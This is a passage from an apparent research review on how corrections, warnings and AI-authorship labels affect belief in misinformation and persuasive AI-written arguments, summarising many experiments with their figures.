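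These figures are probably changes relative to statements without a cue, not sizes of the illusory truth effect itself. Weighted by the number of effect sizes, they average −0.68, which is very close to the estimated difference of −0.66 between statements with a false cue and statements with none, and far from the −0.18 for false cues as a whole. The distinction matters most for labels, whose figure is 0.04. Ye and colleagues describe labels as leaving the illusory truth effect unchanged, which fits reading 0.04 as a change. If it were instead the size of the remaining effect, labels would have removed nearly all of the illusory truth effect.

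Five effect sizes are too few to settle what labels do, and two are too few to say much about immediate feedback. The types of cue also come from different experiments, with different statements and instructions. The −1.12 is based on seven effect sizes from experiments on single statements, so it can't show that a refutation belongs at the end of a text.

The wording of a label may matter more than its position. In earlier research, "disputed" labels had little effect on belief in repeated false headlines, while "false" labels eliminated the illusory truth effect.

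### Whether a correction spreads the claim

A correction can reduce the effect of repetition and still leave people worse off than if they had never heard the claim. Researchers call this familiarity backfire. The idea comes largely from an unpublished 2007 experiment in which people read a flyer that presented myths about the flu vaccine alongside the facts. As Ecker and colleagues recount, half an hour later these readers misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had not seen the flyer. Debunking guides then advised communicators to avoid repeating a myth if they could.

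Ecker and colleagues looked for the backfire effect among people who first learned of a false claim from its correction. The effect seemed most likely there because the first encounter with a claim should increase its familiarity the most. Their three experiments had 1,718 participants and used bare fact-checks, which gave people little to help them remember the correction. After a week, the only sign of backfire was the rise on the indirect questions in the first experiment.

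In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make backfire more likely by having some people memorise a complicated pattern of dots while they read each fact-check. Distraction makes it harder to remember a correction but should interfere less with a vague sense of familiarity. A week later, these people scored 5.08 out of 10 on the indirect questions, almost the same as people who had seen nothing, who scored 5.11. Those who had memorised a simple pattern scored 4.74, so the fact-checks still helped them. Across all three experiments, the answers to the indirect questions were about nine times more probable if the fact-checks had no effect after a week than if they had an effect.

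Familiarity seemed to make the effect of the corrections fade over time. The second experiment tested some people immediately and others a week later. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly people believed claims they had seen only in fact-checks.

| Claim | People who saw nothing | Right after the fact-check | A week after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked "FALSE" | 4.29 | 2.37 | 3.99 |
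| True, marked "TRUE" | 3.77 | 5.56 | 5.71 |

After a week, fact-checks of false claims had lost most of their effect, while fact-checks of true claims had lost none. Ecker and colleagues' explanation is that familiarity favours belief, so it reinforces the memory of a "TRUE" mark but works against the memory of a "FALSE" one. On the indirect questions, however, the effect of fact-checking true claims also faded.

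In these experiments, the people who read fact-checks may have differed from those who saw nothing in ways other than what they had read. The researchers recruited the two groups separately. Those who saw nothing had only one session, while between about a sixth and a third of those who read fact-checks did not come back a week later.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, avoided this problem by having the same people read some news reports with a correction and others without. Their three experiments, with 1,156 participants, followed up a study in which a correction backfired when it denied something nobody had claimed. In one invented report, a football club left its star player out of a match. In one version, the club's chairman added that the reason was not a failed drug test, which the report had not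 mentioned until then.

Such corrections did not backfire when people answered questions straight after reading. In the second experiment, with 604 people, they at first made people less inclined to accept the denied explanation. A week later this benefit had disappeared, but the corrections still did not backfire. The data from that point were about twelve times more probable if the corrections had no effect than if they had one.

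The third experiment included corrections that readers had reason to doubt, such as a city spokesperson's denial that a stadium had caused a budget deficit. When people answered in their own words, these denials made them more likely to give the denied explanation. One participant reasoned that if officials said it wasn't the stadium, it probably was. The denials did not backfire when the same people used rating scales.

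The written answers may exaggerate the problem. People who have read nothing about a stadium almost never mention one, so any change can only be an increase. But the participant's reasoning also shows that a denial can backfire because people distrust the speaker, without familiarity playing a part. Someone who suspects NASA of a cover-up might take its denial as a sign of guilt, and might treat a chatbot's opening notice the same way.

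### Repetition against correction

Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026), in *Familiarity backfire effects?*, measured the effects of repetition and correction side by side in five studies with 4,337 participants. They used damaging stories about companies, such as one that brewery workers had urinated in Corona beer. Many of the stories had circulated as fake news. Participants rated each story's accuracy from 1 to 4. The researchers counted a correction as backfiring if repetition raised belief by more than the correction lowered it, which did not happen in any of the studies.

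In the first study, repetition raised belief in unlabelled false stories from 2.24 to 2.40. A label calling the stories false, visible while people rated them, lowered belief in the repeated stories to 1.81, but this was still slightly higher than the 1.70 average for new stories with the same label. The label seems to have lowered belief in both new and repeated stories without eliminating the effect of repetition.

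In the fourth study, people saw labels only at first exposure and then rated the stories without them. This is closer to what happens when someone reads a flagged claim and later sees it without the flag.

| Earlier exposure to the false story | Belief, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10 |
| Seen without a label | 2.31 |
| Seen with a "disputed" label | 2.05 |
| Seen with a "false" label | 1.77 |

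People who had seen a story labelled false believed it less than people who had never seen it. The "disputed" label did little more than cancel the effect of repetition. In a follow-up with 994 people, both labels still more than cancelled the effect of repetition after three days. This result is more favourable than what Ecker and colleagues found after a week, perhaps because the delay was shorter or the stories were more memorable than obscure trivia.

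Labeling a story "false" corrected people's beliefs more than it restored their opinions of the companies. On a seven-point scale, people who had read no news rated unknown brands at 4.63 on average. Those who had read a false story about a brand rated it at 3.33, or at 3.60 if the story carried a "false" label. This comparison exaggerates the lasting damage because readers gave their ratings with the story in front of them. Still, a label may persuade people that an accusation is false without restoring their opinion of the accused.

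The three sets of experiments give little reason to avoid repeating a false claim in order to correct it. They give more reason to expect that the effect of a correction without an explanation will fade, and that it won't work on people who distrust its source. Corrections that explain the error may last longer, but these experiments tested only short labels and denials.

### From single sentences to arguments

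Most of this research concerns single sentences. Of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, 309 came from plain statements, 43 from headlines and 12 from opinions or marketing claims. They also left out studies in which people saw a statement more than once before rating it. A chatbot's reply may mention the Moon hoax half a dozen times, and their average of 0.37 doesn't measure the effect of that much repetition.

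Repetition can't explain most of the change in belief in the AI conversations described earlier. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants discussed their conspiracy theory at length whether the model argued for it or against it, yet belief rose in the first group and fell in the second. Familiarity may have added a little to belief in both groups, but the difference between them must come mainly from what the model said about the theory.

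An argument also gives people something to remember besides the claim. Someone who reads the Moon text may forget the hoax's exact wording but remember that the photographs show no stars. That statement is true, so repeating it makes people more confident of a fact. The error is inferring from the missing stars that the photographs were taken in a film studio. Experiments in which people rate separate sentences don't test whether repetition makes such an inference more convincing.

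## What warnings and labels do to a persuasive message

A reader who sees the notice above the Moon text learns that the landings took place and that the argument is a persuasive exercise. She also knows that an AI wrote it, because she asked a chatbot for it. Researchers have mostly tested these reasons for caution separately, and have also tested warnings that a source is politically biased. Labels about who wrote a text usually have little effect on how persuasive it is. Warnings about its purpose or truth can reduce its influence much more, though they rarely remove it altogether.

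### Labels saying that an AI wrote the text

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers learned that an expert AI model had written it, some believed a human policy expert had, and the rest got no information about the author. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This shift differed by about a tenth of a point between readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw no label, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded differences larger than two points. The AI label also had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

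Readers had noticed the label, since 94.6 per cent of those shown it believed it. It also gave many of them new information, because only 31 per cent of people without a label assumed an AI was the author. The only exception the researchers found was that older people responded about three points less favourably to a message labelled as an AI's than to one labelled as a human expert's.

A label adds even less in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone in both groups knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

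Earlier research was less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. This may be consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' findings, because people can rate a message as less persuasive and still be persuaded by it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive after a disclosure halfway through the session, but their attitudes showed no matching change. This evidence is weak because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so participants may have rated the chatbot lower because they had grown tired of it.

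All of these messages argued for policies. An AI label may even make a false factual claim more credible. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate social media posts about food safety and disease, half of them true and half based on debunked rumours. A red notice that the content was AI-generated made the true posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and made the false posts more credible. They suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false post that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a good explanation.

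A simpler possibility is that the label merely made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in an earlier test found credible (above 3.5) and false posts that they found doubtful (between 1.5 and 2.5), so ratings would fall for the true posts and rise for the false ones. Either way, the label did not help people tell true posts from false ones.

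The named author again made no clear difference when the text was longer and more persuasive. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave Americans a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone in the end. ChatGPT wrote the article, but the byline named either ChatGPT or an invented human author. In both experiments, with 603 and 620 people, the article influenced readers' reasoning about as much under either byline.

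### Warnings that the aim is to persuade

A third group in the British chatbot experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. People who had read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more in their minds, but they were not reliably angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the disclosure made people recognise the conversation as an attempt to persuade them, and such recognition is known to prompt resistance.

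The experiment doesn't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may be more on guard after learning that a campaign ordered its chatbot to hide its aim than after learning that a text argues one side. A notice of intent on a requested steelman would disclose only the latter.

A milder warning also worked. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked with a model that tried to change their mind about a political question, and the warning reduced the change in attitude by 48 per cent. In the second experiment, also telling some people which position the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

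The 48 per cent figure is less certain than its confidence interval of 37 to 60 per cent suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the attitude shift by 2.06 points. The estimated shift in the unwarned groups was 8.42 points, so the reduction would be only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.42 estimate is very imprecise. It may also overstate persuasion, because the model argued against the starting position of everyone who had a clear one, and regression to the mean would have moved those people in its direction anyway.

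*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports contrasting results. In three studies with a total of 1,767 people, a pop-up warned readers that a political advertisement seemed to suit their personality and was probably the result of psychological targeting. The warning had no meaningful effect on how persuasive they rated the advertisements, although the studies were large enough to detect a 5 per cent reduction. The results may differ because people already know that advertisements are meant to persuade, whereas many expect a chatbot to inform them. The choice of measure is a less likely explanation, because disclosures tend to affect ratings of a message more than they affect attitudes.

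If that is right, a notice that a text is meant to persuade helps most when readers would not have guessed it themselves. A user who asks for the best case that NASA faked the moon landings already knows the reply will be one-sided, so the notice may add little. It could be more useful to someone who gets the text from a friend.

Both chatbot experiments concerned political questions with reasonable arguments on each side. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. People who know that a political argument is one-sided can often think of some opposing arguments themselves, but few readers of the Moon text could explain the missing stars without help.

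### Warnings that the source is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people hear that it favours the other political party. The study ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 American participants, each of whom held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to talk them out of it.

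Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. A third quarter read the same claim about ChatGPT, along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and saw a picture of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a picture of him with Trump. The remaining participants read no warning.

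| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale from 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice had no detectable effect. Of the people who got the strongest warning, 22.1 per cent abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who got no warning. The transcripts show that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention.

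Here the chatbot was defending the expert consensus, so the warning made people resist better information. The economists' consensus is less certain than the Moon landings, but nothing in the warning would have limited its effect to bad arguments. Readers learned which party the chatbot supposedly favoured, but not whether rent control works. The warnings also came close to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, because the facts about Altman were true but gave Republicans and Democrats opposite impressions of the same model.

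Notices of persuasive intent have a similar weakness. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), training people in how language models work made them harder to persuade in both ethical and unethical scenarios. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning left trust in AI generally intact, but they did not test whether warned people resisted sound arguments less than unsound ones.

### Notices that the content is false

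A notice that a particular claim is false is more informative, because it bears directly on what readers should believe. Deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did, are a demanding test of such notices. A viewer who knows that a video confession is fabricated has no reason to treat it as evidence of guilt.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three such experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, viewers saw what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The official and the influencer were both fictional. Some viewers read beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and in the second experiment others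 read only that deepfakes exist. Afterwards everyone rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained the rating.

The specific warning reduced the deepfake's influence. In the second experiment, 86.5 per cent of unwarned viewers judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 47.1 per cent of those who knew that this video had been flagged. But warned viewers still gave an average rating of 0.62, compared with −0.29 among people who saw a version with the incriminating words covered by noise.

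Some of this influence could have come from viewers who did not believe the warning, so the researchers looked separately at warned viewers who said afterwards that the video was fake.

| Experiment | Warned viewers who thought the deepfake was fake | Of these, judged the person guilty at least partly because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 75 | 28 (54%) |
| 2 (general or specific warning) | 47 of 74 | 21 (45%) |
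| 3 | 30 of 50 | 15 (50%) |

In the first two experiments, only 12 and 10 per cent of the people who saw the obscured video judged Carter guilty based on it. So roughly half of the viewers who accepted that a confession was fake still relied on it. The groups are small, and viewers who accepted the warning may have differed from those who didn't, but the results are very similar across two quite different stories.

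It is less clear that these viewers were making a mistake. The person and the scandal were fictional, and some viewers may have taken the confession as part of the story, much as cinema audiences judge a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though none of the written explanations showed such confusion. Viewers also knew almost nothing else about Carter, so they had little other information to weigh against the video.

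Some of the same researchers later gave people more information. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings were still clearly higher than those from people who had read only the account.

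In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. People believed the disreputable witness less, but the warning had a smaller additional effect when the witness was disreputable. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the video's influence. The researchers suggest that rejecting the accusation left people with an unsolved case, since nobody had offered another suspect. If so, a notice would work better with an alternative explanation, which an attached refutation can supply.

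A notice can correct a false belief about a politician without repairing the politician's reputation, as with the false stories about companies that Nibat and colleagues tested. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes experiments that Michael Hameleers and colleagues conducted in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol, and the Dutch one made a moderate politician appear to give an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers doubted both videos, yet thought less of the politicians afterwards. A point-by-point fact-check lowered belief in the videos further but did not restore the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage still faded within a week, and the American participants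 did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

Similarly, a reader of the Moon text could accept that the landings happened but trust NASA a little less afterward. A study that measured only belief in the landings would not detect that loss of trust.

Vague or mistaken warnings can make people discount true material. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some people saw a genuine recording of the actor playing Carter. Reading a general warning that deepfakes exist lowered their average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make them reliably more likely to call the video fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people learned that at least one of five videos was fake. Only 21.6 per cent selected just the fake, and nearly half wrongly selected more than one video. A correct notice attached to one specific claim, like the one on the Moon text, avoids much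 of this problem.

### Before or after the message

A notice at the top of a text lets readers argue back as they read, while one at the end has to undo an impression they have already formed. Several results fit this account. The warnings that made chatbots less persuasive came before the conversation, and people who had read them argued back more. In the research on repeated statements, warnings worked when they came before people first read the claims, but not when they came just before people rated them.

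In the first experiment with the trickle-down article, however, Spearing and colleagues placed ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes after the article, and it had no detectable effect. A 174-word passage before the article explained why AI systems produce biased and invented information. It made readers trust AI less in general but didn't make them rely less on this article, perhaps because they knew too little economics to see where the argument went wrong.

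The second experiment compared a longer warning about AI, placed before the article, with a 77-word correction placed after it. The correction told readers that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading and listed some criticisms of the theory. It reliably reduced the article's influence (*d* = 0.36), whereas the warning's effect was not reliable (*d* = 0.25). The two effects did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment does not show that late notices work better than early ones. The notices also differed in content, since the warning discussed AI and the correction discussed the article. Readers who got both relied on the article less than readers who got either one alone, and did not differ reliably from people who had read only neutral text.

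The deepfake experiments with politicians have the same limitation. The fact-check shown after the video lowered belief and the general media literacy advice shown before it did almost nothing, but only the fact-check addressed what the politician had supposedly said. None of these studies showed the same notice to some people before the message and to others after it. The content of the notice seems to have mattered at least as much as its timing, and the trickle-down results support using notices both before and after the message.

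### From a faked confession to a written argument

In theory, a warning or label should weaken a written argument less than it weakens a fake video. A confession on video is evidence only if the recording is real, so learning that it is fake should remove all of its force. A written argument relies on reasons, which readers can consider whoever wrote them. This may be why AI labels do so little. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people find logical, fact-based writing credible regardless of its source. Even a notice that the conclusion is false doesn't rebut the reasons given for it. Someone who reads that the Moon landings were real, and then reads that the photos show a black sky without stars, has to conclude that the argument fails somewhere without knowing where.

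Readers of an argument also have less to check a warning against than viewers of a deepfake do, because a well-written steelman has no visual defects to find. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 62 per cent of the warned viewers who recognised the deepfake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, while 42 per cent mentioned the warning. Many apparently preferred their own inspection to the warning.

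Other differences point the opposite way. Video is vivid, and people are used to believing what they see. The viewers had never heard of John Carter, whereas nearly everyone has learned that astronauts walked on the Moon. A notice that matches what a reader already believes should be easier to accept than one that leaves the reader unsure what happened. The deepfake results are therefore a better guide to obscure or new false claims than to famous ones.

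The trickle-down article is the closest of these tests to a flagged steelman, but it concerned a disputed economic theory, and its only specific notice of falsity came with criticisms of the theory. The "false" labels that worked well in the repetition studies accompanied short statements and stories that gave readers few reasons to believe them. It is therefore uncertain how much a notice of falsity alone would weaken a full-length argument for a discredited claim. If the pattern in the other experiments holds, it would weaken the argument considerably for readers who trust the notice, but some of them would still be influenced by reasons they could not answer.

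## Arguments that carry their own refutation or visible flaws

Attaching a refutation to a false argument should protect readers better than only telling them the claim is false, because the refutation also answers the argument's reasons. No known experiment tests this directly by giving people a single AI-written text that argues for a false claim and then refutes it. The nearest is the second trickle-down experiment by Spearing and colleagues, where a 77-word correction followed a one-sided article by ChatGPT. In the corrective conversations run by Costello and colleagues, a separate model gave the refutation after people had learned that the first model misled them. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reversed the order by having people read an AI-written rebuttal of an election rumour before a persuasive article supporting it.

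Spearing and colleagues built a misleading article that was hard to correct. They asked ChatGPT for 20 misleading statements in favour of trickle-down economics, had 59 people rate how persuasive each one was, and used the top seven. One claimed that tax incentives raised innovation at start-ups by 30 per cent and cited a Professor Michael Roberts, who does not exist. The correction did not address the seven arguments one by one.

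People who read the article and the correction still relied on the article more than people who had read neutral text. The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much influence remained. In a comparison of two groups of equal size, the statistic *F* grows with the square of the difference between their averages, so

share of influence removed = 1 − √(*F* for corrected readers against neutral ÷ *F* for uncorrected readers against neutral)

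For the correction, this gives a reduction in the article's influence of 1 − √(12.05 ÷ 37.51), or about 43 per cent. The long warning about AI, placed before the article, reduced it by about 30 per cent, too little to be reliable. The correction and warning together reduced it by about 76 per cent. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their data were only about twice as probable if no influence remained as if some did. As much as a quarter of it may therefore have survived.

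A refutation that addressed each argument might have worked better. Spearing and colleagues note that detailed corrections usually work better than brief ones, and that the effect they found (*d* = 0.36) was less than half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of corrections (0.82).

### Answering an argument or only mentioning it

Persuasion researchers have long asked whether a speaker should bring up the other side's arguments. They call a message *one-sided* if it gives only reasons for its position and *two-sided* if it also includes reasons against it. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it rebuts the opposing reasons and *non-refutational* if it only acknowledges them. For example, someone defending the Moon landings would be giving a one-sided message if she described only the rocks that the astronauts brought back. If she also admitted that the photographs show no stars, her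 message would be two-sided, and if she then explained exposure times, it would be refutational.

Meta-analyses by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 found that two-sided messages persuaded slightly more than one-sided ones if they refuted the objections they raised, and slightly less if they didn't. This doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so it also applies to a steelman of a false claim. An argument that the Moon landings were faked will probably persuade more people if it brings up the rocks brought back by astronauts and explains them away than if it ignores them.

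Answering the other side also helps when the message is a correction. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 adults in China the false claim that pregnant women should not get a flu vaccine, followed by a correction. One version gave only the evidence that the vaccine is safe. The other began with common worries about its risks and then rebutted them. People who read the rebuttal rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine at 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.34 for the one-sided version, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

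Some corrections were attributed to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and others to the national health authority. Answering the worries raised belief in the chatbot's correction from 5.09 to 5.56, still slightly below the 5.66 for the health authority's correction that didn't answer them. The gain looks larger for the chatbot than for the health authority, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

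Xu and colleagues did not measure what people believed beforehand, and every group read the false claim, a correction, or both. Their result shows that answering a worry works better than ignoring it once people have encountered the claim, but it can't show whether those people ended up better informed than if nobody had raised the subject.

Stating an opponent's view fairly may also help persuade them. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport that people are more open to persuasion once they see that the other person has understood them. A believer in the Moon hoax might then take a refutation more seriously if it followed a good steelman of their view. The paper's experiments do not settle this, because participants watched other people argue, and the speakers restated the opposing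 view without refuting it.

A typical two-sided message spends most of its length on its own case and mentions the opposing one briefly. A chatbot that agrees to write the best case that NASA faked the moon landings does the reverse, giving a long argument for the false claim and a shorter rebuttal. The small advantage of refutational messages may not carry over to such a text.

### Two sides shown as equals

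Journalists who give equal space to both sides of a settled question create *false balance*. A television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that humans are warming the planet may make viewers think that scientists are evenly divided. In experiments published by the psychologist Derek Koehler in 2016, all participants learned how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts, even though they could see the full count.

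AI models can produce the same effect, since they readily write a fluent paragraph for either side of a question. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes research by Borah and colleagues in which people made more mistakes about rumours and headlines when they also read AI-written statements supporting and refuting them. But showing both sides can also help, depending largely on what people would have read instead.

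In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check against Wikipedia. One group got no help, and a second read relevant Wikipedia passages. A third read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, of whether the claim was true. A fourth read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth read both the passages and the single explanation.

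GPT-3.5's single explanations gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. Readers judged 87 per cent of those claims correctly, but only 35 per cent of the claims where the explanation was wrong, compared with 49 per cent for people who judged the same claims without help. Showing readers two opposing explanations raised accuracy on these claims from 35 to 56 per cent. But it lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 per cent on the claims where the single explanation had been right, because readers now had to choose between two plausible paragraphs.

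These figures show how reliable a model has to be before a single explanation serves readers better than a pair. If *p* is the share of single explanations that are right, the two formats lead to equal accuracy when

14*p* = 21(1 − *p*)

because the pair costs readers 14 percentage points where the single explanation is right and gains them 21 where it is wrong. The solution is *p* = 0.6. GPT-3.5 was already above that level, and a current model explaining why the Moon landings were real is far above it.

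An experiment with contested medical claims produced very similar numbers. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views, and had them judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other for three rounds. In the others, one copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. Participants could ask questions in both formats.

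Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. The single adviser left average accuracy almost unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 per cent after) because large shifts towards and away from the right answer nearly cancelled out. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, only 49.3 per cent of judges kept it. Among judges with mainstream views, about 36 per cent of initially right answers became wrong after a session with the single adviser, compared with 13 per cent after a debate. Among the sceptics, the two formats did not differ reliably.

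The published session counts let readers separate the results for honest and dishonest advisers and compare them with those of Si and colleagues.

| What people had to go on | Correct answers, Si and colleagues | Correct answers, Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Their own judgement | 59% | 62% |
| An AI arguing for the wrong answer | 35% | 37% |
| An AI arguing for the right answer | 87% | 84% |
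| AI arguments for both answers | about 69% | 70% |

In both experiments, people did far better when they saw arguments for both answers than when they saw only a case for the wrong one, but clearly worse than when they saw only a case for the right one. If readers are going to see a steelman of a false claim anyway, adding the other side should help them a great deal. But a developer who can leave out the steelman has reason to expect that the refutation alone will lead to more accurate beliefs than the two together.

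The harm is probably smaller for a reply like the Moon text. Neither experiment told people which side was right, whereas the Moon text opens by stating that the landings took place and refutes the argument from a position of authority. A reader who trusts the model doesn't have to work out which side is right. The table's results apply better to a reply that sets out "the case for" and "the case against" under matching headings and leaves the reader to decide.

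### Debates on unfamiliar subjects

Computer scientists study such debates because they hope that people could use them to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so the important cases are subjects the judge has never heard of. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known developments in science and technology as debate topics. Some participants, for instance, thought that supersonic airliners had never existed, then read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for such aircraft or had only supported early research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words.

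Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, but not among people who questioned a single AI adviser (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Some of the debate group's gain may have been regression to the mean, because the group started well below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. Its final score also had a margin of error of about ten points, so these people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy also rose in two further groups that read a debate before discussing it, from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. Neither increase was reliable alone, but accuracy rose in all three groups that read a debate.

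Debate seems to help people who would otherwise rely on a wrong belief or adviser, without making them very good at finding the truth. This matters for obscure false claims, because someone who reads both sides of a question about 1970s aviation policy has little besides the arguments to go on. Almost every reader of the Moon text, by contrast, already knows which side is right.

### Sources beside the explanation

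Paired explanations were no better than showing people the Wikipedia passages. With the passages, accuracy was 79 per cent on the claims that GPT-3.5 had got right and 54 per cent on those it had got wrong, compared with 73 and 56 per cent with the pairs. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, against one minute for a single explanation. Adding the single explanation to the passages didn't reliably improve accuracy.

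People seem to value being able to check the evidence behind an AI model's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a model's verdict on claims from fact-checking websites, along with two documents the model had used. Participants could open the documents on the same screen, and they overwhelmingly named them as the most useful information, whether or not the verdict was right. They opened the documents less often when the verdict came with an explanation, but turned back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate.

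A refutation that displays its sources could help careful readers. Just linking to the sources may not be enough, since in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

### How much a refutation should explain

Research on corrections generally favours detail, with one puzzling exception. In 2017, Chan and colleagues published *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants. They estimated three effects, which the invented ratings of the Moon hoax from the opening section can illustrate: 32 after the argument alone, 17 after the full text and 15 after an unrelated text. The *misinformation effect* is 32 − 15 = 17 points, the *debunking effect* is 32 − 17 = 15 points, and the *persistence* of the misinformation is 17 − 15 = 2 points. When an experiment includes all three groups, the effects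 have to add up:

misinformation effect = debunking effect + persistence

The average effects in the meta-analysis were very large. Misinformation changed beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and debunking changed them by 1.14 to 1.33. After debunking, an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations remained, about a third of the original. More of the effect remained when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the misinformation.

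Debunking was stronger in studies with more detailed corrections, but so was persistence. Detail can't have increased both in the same experiment, because for a given rise in belief from the misinformation, each extra point of debunking reduces persistence by one point. Both can be larger only where the misinformation had a larger effect to begin with.

Detailed refutations may be associated with more persistent misinformation because researchers write longer corrections for more convincing claims. Suppose a flimsy rumour raises belief by 20 points and a brief denial lowers it by 12, leaving 8. A persuasive article raises belief by 40 points and a detailed refutation lowers it by 28, leaving 12. The detailed refutation would be associated with both more debunking and more persistence, even though it removed 70 per cent of the increase in belief and the brief denial removed only 60 per cent.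 The meta-analysis can't confirm this explanation because it compared different studies, but the possibility makes its result weak evidence that detail does harm.

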